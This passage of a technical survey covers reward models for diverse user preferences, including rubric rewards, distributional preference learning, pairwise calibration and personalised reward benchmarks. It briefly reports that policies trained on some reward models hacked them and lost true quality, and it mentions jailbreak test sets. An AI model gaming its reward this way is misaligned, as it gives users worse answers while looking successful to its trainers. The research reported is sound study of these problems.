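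Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a model from educational testing. They assume that each response has an overall quality $q$, and that the chance of meeting criterion $k$ is

$$P(s_k = 1 \mid q) = \Phi\big(a_k(q - b_k)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_k$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_k$ controls how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and keeps learning from the judge's verdicts as the policy improves. The reward is the value of $q$ that best explains all the verdicts on a response, after allowing for a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

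Suppose two nutrition essays differ only on the 2-point criteria. The first admits the drawback but uses jargon, and the second omits the drawback but uses plain wording, so a weighted sum gives them the same score. Suppose also that admitting a drawback is a strong sign of a good essay, with $a = 2$, while plain wording is a weak one, with $a = 0.5$. Using only these two criteria, with both difficulties at zero and a standard normal prior, the first essay's estimated quality is 0.36 and the second's is −0.36, so the policy learns to admit drawbacks.

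With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the judge, this reward raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum across four datasets. The gains were larger on difficult criteria in medicine and science. But each result comes from a single training run, and with two other policies the differences were only −0.2 and +0.1 points. The method may be more useful for reducing the number of criteria that need checking. By choosing the most informative ones, it could skip half and still come within 0.1 points of a weighted sum that used them all.

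The method is less suited to users with unusual priorities because the reward depends on the verdicts and the estimated difficulty and discrimination, not on the assigned points. A student who cares far more about plain wording than about drawbacks can't express that by giving plain wording more points. The model also assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as quality rises. This suits a medical rubric where all the criteria point towards good care, but not a request for an answer that is both thorough and short. Yazdani and colleagues limit the method to rubrics with one shared target, and suggest that a version with several targets could handle explicit trade-offs.

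### Whose intent does the rubric carry?

In the worked example, each student's goal determined the criteria, but rubrics often reflect someone else's standards. Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics used the standards of the reference answers. One rubric, for a patient with dangerously acidic blood, gave 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, because the reference answer recommended it. Expert standards are appropriate for a factual question like the right dose, but less so for how long or blunt the explanation should be.

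Developers also add their own intentions to rubrics. In early tests of the checklist method, some policies wrote overviews of a response instead of the response. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist, with maximum importance, that the response address the request without excessive or off-topic information and match the request's tone. Most users would agree with this requirement, but the checklist of someone who enjoys digressions would include a developer's preference they don't share.

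Models that write rubrics differ in which criteria they treat as important. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), evaluator models that each wrote their own rubric agreed only weakly on scores, with average agreement of 0.22 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.25 for Qwen3-235B, where 1 would be perfect. Reusing identical rubrics raised agreement to about 0.59. A shared rubric therefore makes grading look more objective, but much of the agreement comes from the evaluators applying the same author's choices.

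In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), community members chose the criteria by picking the 5 to 10 features they considered essential to a respectful picture of an object such as a guide cane. The researchers then looked for what automatically generated rubrics had left out. This method works well when a community broadly agrees on what matters, but it can overlook members who disagree.

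A rubric shared by all users can also reintroduce the majority's preferences through its weights. Suppose the developer of the college chatbot replaces the pooled reward with two criteria, one for explaining the Pell Grant and one for covering other content. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes several ways to set the weights. Experts can choose them, which is expensive, a language model can assign them, or the developer can estimate them from sources such as pairwise comparisons. If the developer fits them to the same customers' comparisons, and each response meets only one criterion, the weight for other content comes out 1.39 higher, the same gap that the pooled reward model learned. A rubric can neglect the low-income students even without comparisons. If its author never thinks of financial aid, the rubric will have no criterion for explaining the grant, so explaining it earns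 nothing.

Even when the criteria and weights are agreed, the judge's own standards can affect the score. Suppose a criterion gives credit to a chatbot that changes its answer only for a principled reason. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) contrasts a strict reading, in which only peer-reviewed evidence counts, with a permissive one that also accepts lived experience. The same conversation can score differently under the two readings.

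*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* measures how much such differences can matter, using ratings from MultiPref. The researchers took each person's scores on each criterion and picked a winner only when one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This winner contradicted the person's own overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the researchers instead used the average of other people's criterion scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. The criteria and the rule were the same, so nearly all of the extra disagreement came from whose scores the researchers used. A rubric in the user's own words may therefore still misrepresent them if the judge reads "clear" or "helpful" differently.

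### Rubrics for one user

A language model can infer a user's criteria from their past writing. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model read samples of a person's texts and propose criteria, each about a single trait of style, structure or content. They keep a criterion only if the sample texts consistently meet it. They then train the model that writes the criteria, rewarding it when the person's real text scores higher than imitations by other models. This training discourages criteria such as "is well written", which almost any competent text would meet.

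The method was tested on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines from more than 5,000 users. A text passed only if it met every criterion for that user. These results are for one of the two main versions.

| Texts | User's own text passed | Best imitation passed | Text without personalisation passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
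| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily distinguish a user's writing from generic text, but only narrowly from the best imitation. Training the 8-billion-parameter model that writes the criteria still helped. Before training, it produced usable rubrics for only 49% to 75% of users, compared with at least 99% afterwards, and on two of the three datasets the best imitation passed more often than the user's own text.

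How people write is also imperfect evidence of what they want to read. Someone who posts terse reviews may want a detailed answer about their medication. The method gives every surviving criterion equal weight, so it can capture that a user tends to be brief and ironic but not which trait matters more. Qiu and colleagues add that it works poorly for people with little history and treats every user's preferences as fixed.

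*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) asks users for their criteria directly, having them name each criterion, describe three to six levels of quality for it, and set its percentage weight. Because writing a good rubric is hard, a language model grades the user's rubric against a second one, which checks whether the criteria fit the task, the levels are distinct and the wording is descriptive. The user can ask why the rubric received its grade and how to improve it, and can return to revise the rubric after applying it to a piece of writing.

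In an experiment with 36 people, rubrics made with the tool scored 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 when people saw scores without explanations and 78.4 when they got general comments. These scores came from the same second rubric that guided the feedback, so they measure how well formed a rubric is, not whether it captures what its author wants. People found the tool more helpful than scores alone, but did not report a significantly greater sense of control.

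In a separate experiment, 48 people revised essays with a standard rubric. Scores on that rubric rose by 30.8 points with the tool, 23.8 with an unexplained rubric, and 16.2 with general comments. The difference between the tool and the unexplained rubric was not statistically significant. Two writing tutors who graded a sample of the essays largely agreed with the model's total scores, so the improvement was probably real. But everyone used the same rubric, so the experiment tests the effect of explanations more than that of personal criteria.

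Only six people went through the whole process of writing, applying and revising a rubric. They revised their rubrics about twice on average before they were satisfied, and some found it tiring to judge the rubric and the writing at the same time. One participant noticed that the criterion for organisation was also prompting changes to grammar, and decided to limit it to structure.

Neither group of researchers trained a policy on the resulting rubrics, so whether users would prefer such a policy's responses remains untested. The participant's correction suggests that it would matter whether a rubric was used before or after the user corrected it. A developer who had used the first draft as a reward would have trained the policy to fix grammar when the user cared about structure.

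## What does predicting a distribution of preferences add?

Unlike intent-conditioned reward models and rubrics, a distributional preference model doesn't need anyone to state or guess the user's intent. It can learn from the same anonymous comparisons as a pooled reward model, but it predicts a range of scores for each response, which is wide when preferences differ between people or contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions in 2023, under the name distributional preference learning (DPL).

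### Two ways to describe the spread

The mean-and-variance version gives each response a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted chance that someone prefers $y_1$ is the chance that a score drawn from its curve is higher than one drawn from the curve of $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

As in Bradley–Terry training, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. When the means differ by 1, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the response with the higher mean is about 92% if both standard deviations are 0.5, and about 64% if both are 2.

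The categorical version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$ and predicts a probability for each one. If the annotator preferred $y_1$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid x,y_1)\, p(u_j \mid x,y_2)\, o_{ij}$$

where $o_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i > u_j$, one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. This version can represent a response that half of people love and half dislike, whereas a bell curve can only be wide. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a newer model of this type and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case, in which every response's distribution has the same fixed shape.

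For a single pair of responses, predicting a distribution adds nothing. Ordinary scores that differ by 2.46 also predict a 92% preference for the higher-scored response, and a difference of 0.57 predicts 64%. A developer who only wants smaller score gaps on contested pairs can therefore keep the single score. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for ten judgements on each pair and trained the reward model to leave a wider gap when the judgements agreed. On prompts with several acceptable answers, this raised the correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimates of how preferences would split. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63, though the whole test set had only 150 pairs.

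The difference appears with three or more responses. The risky wedding toast beats both the gentle and the plain one by 60% to 40%. To match these results, a Bradley–Terry model would have to give the gentle and plain toasts equal scores, but the gentle toast beats the plain one by 90% to 10%. A model that gives each toast a bell curve of scores can fit all three results almost exactly.

| Toast | Mean | Standard deviation |
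|---|---|---|
| Risky | 27 | 100 |
| Gentle | 1.8 | 1 |
| Plain | 0 | 1 |

These values predict that people will prefer the risky toast to the gentle one 60% of the time, the risky to the plain 61% of the time, and the gentle to the plain 90% of the time. The model's output also shows that the risky toast divides people, which can't be represented with a single score.

The fitted means are still not average utilities. In the college chatbot example, the grant information has an average utility of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and the other content has an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Bell curves with these values would predict that the grant information wins 62% of comparisons, but it wins only 20%. With two bell curves, the response that wins more comparisons always has the higher mean, so training would push the grant information's mean below the other content's.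 Ranking by the mean would therefore still not help the low-income students.

Both versions also draw the two scores independently, as if different people had judged the two responses. Even with the correct distribution of utilities for each response, the categorical version would predict that the grant information wins 28% of comparisons. It can pair a wealthy student's score for the grant information with a poorer student's score for the other content, although no student holds both opinions.

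### Disagreement and scarce data

A reward model can also be uncertain because it was trained on too little data. If 8 out of 10 annotators prefer a response, the best estimate of its support is 80%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If 8,000 out of 10,000 prefer it, the estimate is the same but the standard error is only 0.4 points. Annotators disagree equally in both cases, and DPL is meant to measure this disagreement, which collecting more data doesn't remove.

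Uncertainty from scarce data appears as variation between models. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with the same training data and settings gave different scores to the same response. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates reward models that express this uncertainty by adding upper and lower bounds to each score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures scarce data by differences within a group of models and disagreement by differences between annotations, then discounts the reward for each. More comparisons would resolve the uncertainty from scarce data, but addressing disagreement means finding out who is asking.

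Careless annotators can make disagreement look larger than it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies labels for hateful and offensive posts, had only three annotators per post, too few to rule this out. Carelessness can also skew the distribution in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators who answered less consistently tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). A model that treated their answers as a distinct set of values would overstate how many people find harmful content acceptable.

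### Is the predicted spread accurate?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs of responses that divided annotators from pairs on which they agreed. They measured how often a model rated a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. Models trained with the original mean-and-variance loss scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but they were much worse than Bradley–Terry models at predicting which response annotators preferred, with 53% accuracy on MultiPref compared with about 66%.

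Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using ties and the strength of each preference, and letting the two scores be correlated. These changes raised the detection scores to 0.62 and 0.58 and restored accuracy to the level of Bradley–Terry. A categorical model trained on annotators' ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable from the text, but these models detected it poorly.

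Comparisons don't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction. If two responses' means are 4 apart and each has a standard deviation of 2, the predicted chance that the response with the higher mean is preferred is 92%. It is also 92% with a gap of 1 and deviations of 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of responses to one prompt. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the scale could differ between prompts, and a larger predicted deviation doesn't prove that a prompt is more contested.

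Fang and colleagues set the scale with two extra labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response's quality follows a bell curve, with an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1. The mean must be 1, because half of a bell curve lies above its mean. The standard deviation must also be 1, because 84% of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean.

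In the experiments, these labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the predicted spread may partly reflect how the judges graded. The labels are also extra training data that the baselines did not have. With MultiPref as the preference data and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, accuracy rose from 71.7% for Bradley–Terry to 80.4% on RewardBench, but fell from 59.3% to 58.2% on PPE-P, a test of human preferences.

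*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does not assume any shape for the distribution. Its model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt and response, until a plausible set of scores remains. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores whose distribution can have several peaks.

They compared the samples with repeated human ratings of helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. The predictions had separate peaks for 63% of responses that received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Separate peaks are therefore a weak sign of real disagreement.

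### Ranking by a low quantile

With a predicted distribution, a developer can rank responses by something other than the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01 quantile, the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. A response with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 gets 0.53, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 gets −1.49. The first response therefore ranks higher under this cautious rule, despite its lower mean.

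Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest response for some pairs and the less harmful one for others. When a developer pools the two sets, the criterion becomes hidden context. In the original data, the criterion could be inferred from the prompts, since most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, which makes the conflict between criteria sharper than in the original dataset.

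DPL detected the pooling through a measure of explained variance,

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

which is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. If the means have a variance of 4 and the average variance around them is 1, $r^2$ is 0.8. For the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 with both. The categorical version's values also fell, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. Since the two versions gave such different values for the same data, a developer should compare $r^2$ only within one version.

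The next test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, pooled labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
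| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard pooled model when they ranked responses by the mean of the predicted distribution, so the improvement came from using a low quantile instead. A harmful response that follows the user's request scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, which gives it a wide distribution and a low score at that quantile. The best result cut failures from 47 pairs to 25.

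This 2023 experiment used a small model, Llama-2-7B, and tested only how the reward model ranked existing responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on the low quantile. Such a policy might find harmful responses for which the reward model wrongly predicts a narrow spread, and a test on a fixed set of 187 pairs can't detect this.

### Distributional models in policy training

Two of the 2026 models have since provided rewards for training policies. Fang and colleagues used theirs to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a larger reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality. The policies soon hacked both the plain mean-and-variance model and a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, and their true quality fell. With the two extra labels, quality stayed high throughout training. Predicting a spread alone therefore did not prevent reward hacking. When Fang and colleagues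 used different quantiles to choose the best of several responses, lower quantiles selected better responses on average.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on their diffusion model's scores. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two conventional reward models. They averaged the sampled scores into a single reward and did not use their spread, so the policy's gain is evidence only of a better average. When they used the spread to choose between existing responses, by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, accuracy improved by less than 0.4 percentage points.

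Neither experiment shows whether minorities were better served. Fang and colleagues' measure of true quality is a single pooled score, so it would penalise a policy for giving some users an answer that most people dislike.

### Pairwise calibration

A set of complete reward functions can represent disagreement without predicting a spread for each response. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, ask that the set split on each pair of responses in the same proportion as annotators do. If function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the predicted share who prefer $y_1$ is

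$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

where the indicator is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share is at most $\varepsilon$. For the college chatbot, five equally weighted functions would match the 80–20 split if four of them preferred the other content and one preferred the grant information. Because each function ranks all the responses, the one that prefers the grant can also have consistent views about loans or cheaper colleges.

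Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is always enough. To see why, we can pick $k$ annotators at random and use their reward functions. If a share $p$ of all annotators prefers $y_1$, the expected squared error on that pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points. At least one set of 25 annotators must have an error that low.

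This proves that a good set exists, but nobody observes annotators' full reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is also NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time and train each one on the errors the current set still makes.

They did this with eight small reward models on each of four datasets, and compared the sets with an ideal single function that always picks the majority's choice. That function is treated as predicting 100% or 0% for every pair, so its squared error on an 80–20 pair is 0.04. On new prompts, sets of two to four functions already had lower error than the ideal function, and the gains levelled off at around six. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can predict 80% through the size of its score gap, so the experiment doesn't show that a set predicts vote shares better than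 such a model does. The set's advantage is that its members ranked new responses differently, so each could train a policy with a different outlook.

Matching the split on every pair doesn't determine how people rank all the options. Suppose half of people rank the wedding toasts risky, gentle, plain, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody's favourite is the gentle toast. If all six possible orders were equally common, every pair would still split 50–50, but the gentle toast would be the favourite of a third of people. Pairwise splits can't distinguish these populations, so a calibrated set may contain viewpoints that no real group holds.

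### Which answer does this user want?

Even with a perfectly predicted distribution of preferences, a chatbot can't determine which of the two pizza essays a particular student needs. Pairwise calibration has the same limit. Halpern and colleagues suggest letting users choose the policy that fits them best, which requires them to state a preference.

Defenders can reply that knowing about disagreement is useful even when its cause is unknown. The chatbot could ask a question, give a cautious answer, or offer a range of answers. Wang and colleagues' results give some support to holding back in uncertain cases. When their reward model skipped the 30% of comparisons where its predictions were most uncertain, its accuracy on one helpfulness test rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A chatbot could ask the user a question in those cases.

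How often a chatbot asks unnecessary questions depends on how well the model detects disagreement. At Zhang and colleagues' best detection score of 0.65, a chatbot that asked a question in half of the contested cases would also ask one in about 30% of the cases where people agree. This estimate assumes that the predicted levels of disagreement follow bell curves of equal width for contested and agreed pairs.

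Training may also discourage clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings of an ambiguous prompt, but 6.9 to responses that asked for clarification. A policy trained on such grades would learn to cover several readings instead of asking for clarification, which suits a short factual question better than a request for a five-paragraph essay.

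Offering a range of answers across many conversations raises a different problem. The reward then depends on a group of responses, and GRPO cancels out any reward that the whole group shares. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) trained policies to match the spread of answers in opinion surveys. In one setting, standard GRPO moved further from the survey answers during training. A version designed for group-dependent rewards had lower error at every checkpoint.

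### When caution works against a minority

Ranking responses by a low quantile gives small groups a veto, which protects them from responses that would hurt them. Suppose 95% of users value a joke at 5, the other 5% find it deeply offensive and value it at −20, and everyone values a plain answer at 2. The joke has the higher mean, 3.75, but its 0.01 quantile is −20, so the plain answer ranks higher.

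The same rule works against a minority that wants something other people don't care for. With the true means and standard deviations from the college example, the 0.01 quantile is −7.3 for the grant information and −0.13 for the other content, even though no student values the grant information below 0. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the large benefit to poorer students makes it look as if the information would badly harm others. A more accurate distribution removes this error, but the rule still wouldn't favour the grant information, because the actual 0.01 quantile is 0 for both kinds of content. In the wedding-toast fit, the risky toast likewise ranks first by mean but last by quantile, although 60% of people like it best.

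Other cautious methods have milder versions of this problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives a response the average reward of its group when two judges strongly disagree about it, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages it. If the judges strongly disagree about responses that mention the Pell Grant, a chatbot that rarely mentioned it before training would not learn to mention it more. Halpern and colleagues show how to exclude extreme views by removing reward functions that conflict too often with the population's preferences. This may also exclude a minority with unusual but harmless tastes.

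A veto is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for tastes, because a jailbreak can do serious harm and little is lost by refusing. For tastes, caution works better after the model has some information about the user. If a student has said that money is tight, the relevant distribution covers only students in that position. They value the grant information at 10 and the other content at 0, so even the most cautious ranking puts the grant information first.

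## Do these methods weaken the pull of majority taste?

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a method weakens the pull of majority taste, because a reward model can predict most people's choices well and still fail a minority. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, give an example from DSP, a benchmark with common and rare styles of preference. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model picked the preferred response 71.7% of the time. It was right 78.8% of the time for the common styles but only 31.5% for the rare ones, where it usually ranked the responses the wrong way round. These figures imply that the rare styles made up about 15% of the test data, so predicting them as accurately as the common ones would raise overall accuracy by only about seven points.

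The accuracy for each group or user and the gap between the best- and worst-served are better measures. The gap alone can mislead. If accuracy for the majority fell from 79% to 60% while accuracy for the minority stayed at 31%, the gap would shrink from 48 points to 29 and nobody would be better off. Zhao and colleagues look for a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and no group loses.

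Better rewards also have to improve the policy's outputs before users benefit, but many experiments, including the jailbreak test of distributional models, don't test for that improvement. These experiments show at most that a better training signal is available.

### Prompting with a demographic group

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions existing reward models favour. Seven open models scored every answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned each question's scores into percentages, with higher-scoring answers getting a larger share, and compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The alignment measure is

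$$A = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}}$$

averaged over questions, where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of percentages and $D_{\max}$ is the largest distance possible. Suppose a group splits 20–50–30 over three ordered answers and the reward model's percentages are 50–30–20. Turning one split into the other moves people by an average of 0.4 steps along the scale. The maximum is 2 steps, so the alignment is 0.8.

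Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group, but group rankings were similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and near zero for citizenship (0.05). The best-matched respondents were Southerners with less formal education, while people with strong political views and members of some religious groups were matched less closely. The best-matched groups were therefore not simply the largest ones.

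The measure has a weakness that could explain part of this pattern. A reward model that gave all three answers the same score would have an alignment of 0.92 with the group in the example, higher than that of the model with a definite ranking. Groups whose answers are evenly spread will look well represented by any reward model with small score gaps. Elle's tests for stereotypes avoid this problem because they depend only on which answer scores highest. The models were much less consistent on these tests, where some tended to favour stereotyped answers and others favoured the response that the question had no clear answer.

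Elle then tried to steer the models by adding a demographic description to the prompt, such as a short biography or an instruction to answer as a woman would. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the description. In a stereotype test of five of the models, the added text made two more likely to favour stereotypes, made one less likely to, and changed the other two only slightly.

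These reward models date from 2023, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. Newer ones do react to demographic information. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored the same response under two prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. Responses scored higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. If two responses were otherwise equal, a difference of 0.15 would give the tailored one a predicted 54% chance of being preferred. A policy trained on these scores would therefore learn to tailor its answers, but the test doesn't show that the people described would prefer the tailored answers.

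Examples of someone's choices can steer a reward model much further, as the experiments with reversed preferences showed. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* also gives a way to measure whether the model shifts by the right amount. The researchers flip a growing share of the example choices, from none to all, and check whether the model follows the flipped preference on the same share of new pairs. A model that always followed the majority of the examples would fail this test even if it could follow a complete reversal.

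Written values are less dependable when there are many of them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave language models a system prompt that ranked 16 values in the order the models had stated. A few small models then made choices that matched the ranking somewhat better, but many matched it less well, including all the Claude models tested. The paper cites earlier work in which such prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values and 4% with six. These were ordinary language models, but developers often use them as judges, and a judge given a long list of a user's values could have the same difficulty.

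### Testing reward models on personal criteria

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test from real users' questions, each with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the user's criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. This produced 2,830 pairs about the arts, lifestyle and society. Human annotators rated the responses on the user's criteria, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to those written to meet them and about 1.5 to the others.

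The best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% in its strongest subject. In the main results, the models had no access to the user's profile, so this figure shows how often a user's criteria match the model's default standard for a good answer, rather than how well the model personalises.

The reward models' accuracy may also reflect differences that have nothing to do with the user. Annotators rated the preferred responses about 4.9 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6, so the pairs were not quite equal in general quality. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of common function words, such as "the" and "of", picked the preferred response up to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this too low for style to be a reliable shortcut, but many of the reward models scored only between 60% and 70%, so style could explain a good part of their success. Paraphrasing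 the responses hardly changed the models' accuracy, which is evidence against the simplest version of the style explanation.

In a separate comparison, Ma and colleagues built a profile of each user from ten past questions and the background the user had given. Giving this profile directly to general reward models made them less accurate. The profile described what the user had asked before, but the model still had to work out what they wanted now. When a second model was trained to turn the profile into criteria for the current question, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no profile. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in translating a profile into a goal.

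Models trained for personalisation gave mixed results. Adding a written summary of the user raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 of 15 with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The choice of base model sometimes mattered far more than the summary. A Bradley–Terry reward model built on the 3B model scored 69–71% without the summary, while one built on the 8B model scored 60–62% with it. Some versions without a summary still received other information about the user, so the comparison may understate what a profile contributes.

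When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's actual criteria along with the profile, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This is direct evidence that a written goal can overcome a reward model's default preferences, but the test was easy because Gemini had itself written one response to satisfy those criteria and the other to avoid them.

### Do better scores lead to better policies?

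Ma and colleagues used six of the reward models in two experiments to improve a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In one, best-of-N sampling, the language model wrote 16 responses and the reward model chose one. In the other, they trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger model then graded the answers against each user's criteria.

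The language model's average score was 0.136 at the start. The best reward model, InternLM2 7B, raised it to 0.226 when used to choose among responses and to 0.333 when used for training. InternLM2 1.8B came second in both experiments, with 0.219 and 0.329, even though it had the lowest accuracy on the benchmark, where it picked the preferred response only 54% of the time on average, far below the other five reward models.

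The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final scores was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model will steer a policy, and it predicted this better than two older benchmarks did. But with only six reward models, correlations this small could easily arise by chance. The paper's confidence intervals account for the number of response pairs but not for the number of reward models.

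PPO was also unstable. Two reward models produced policies that scored below the starting model, and training had no penalty for diverging from that model. Since the reward models never saw a profile, the gains came from answers that met many users' criteria at once. The experiment therefore tests whether general training can help people with particular needs, but not whether a policy can learn to treat those people differently.

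### Rare preferences in personalised reward models

A reward model that is given information about the user may not learn to use it for everyone. The usual loss sums errors over all comparisons, so common preferences have more influence on the model's shared parameters. Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on the DSP and Personal-LLM benchmarks.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
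|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimisation | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The three personalised methods listed after Bradley–Terry all left a substantial gap on Personal-LLM. Variational preference learning, which encodes past choices as a vector, was no better for minorities than the ordinary model, but P-RLHF more than doubled the minority's accuracy on DSP with little change for the majority.

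Zhao and colleagues' method, PAFO, first trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons. It then fine-tunes a copy of that model, called a specialist, on each minority group's data. Finally, it trains a single model to match the relevant specialist on each comparison. Suppose a specialist scores one response 1.5 points above another for a user in its group, which corresponds to an 82% chance that the user prefers it. The single model learns to predict 82% from the user's ID and past choices, without a group label. It also learns from users' actual choices, which limits how far it can copy a specialist's mistakes.

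PAFO improved accuracy for the minority on both benchmarks and kept the majority's accuracy on DSP within 0.1 points of the Bradley–Terry model's. Giving rare preferences more weight in training, a simpler method, achieved much of the same gain. It came within two points of PAFO for both minorities but lowered the DSP majority's accuracy by 2.4 points. A gap of 16 points also remained on Personal-LLM. Researchers still need group labels during training, and a new user without a learned ID would have to rely on past choices alone. None of these results involved training a policy.

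### One reward model for each group

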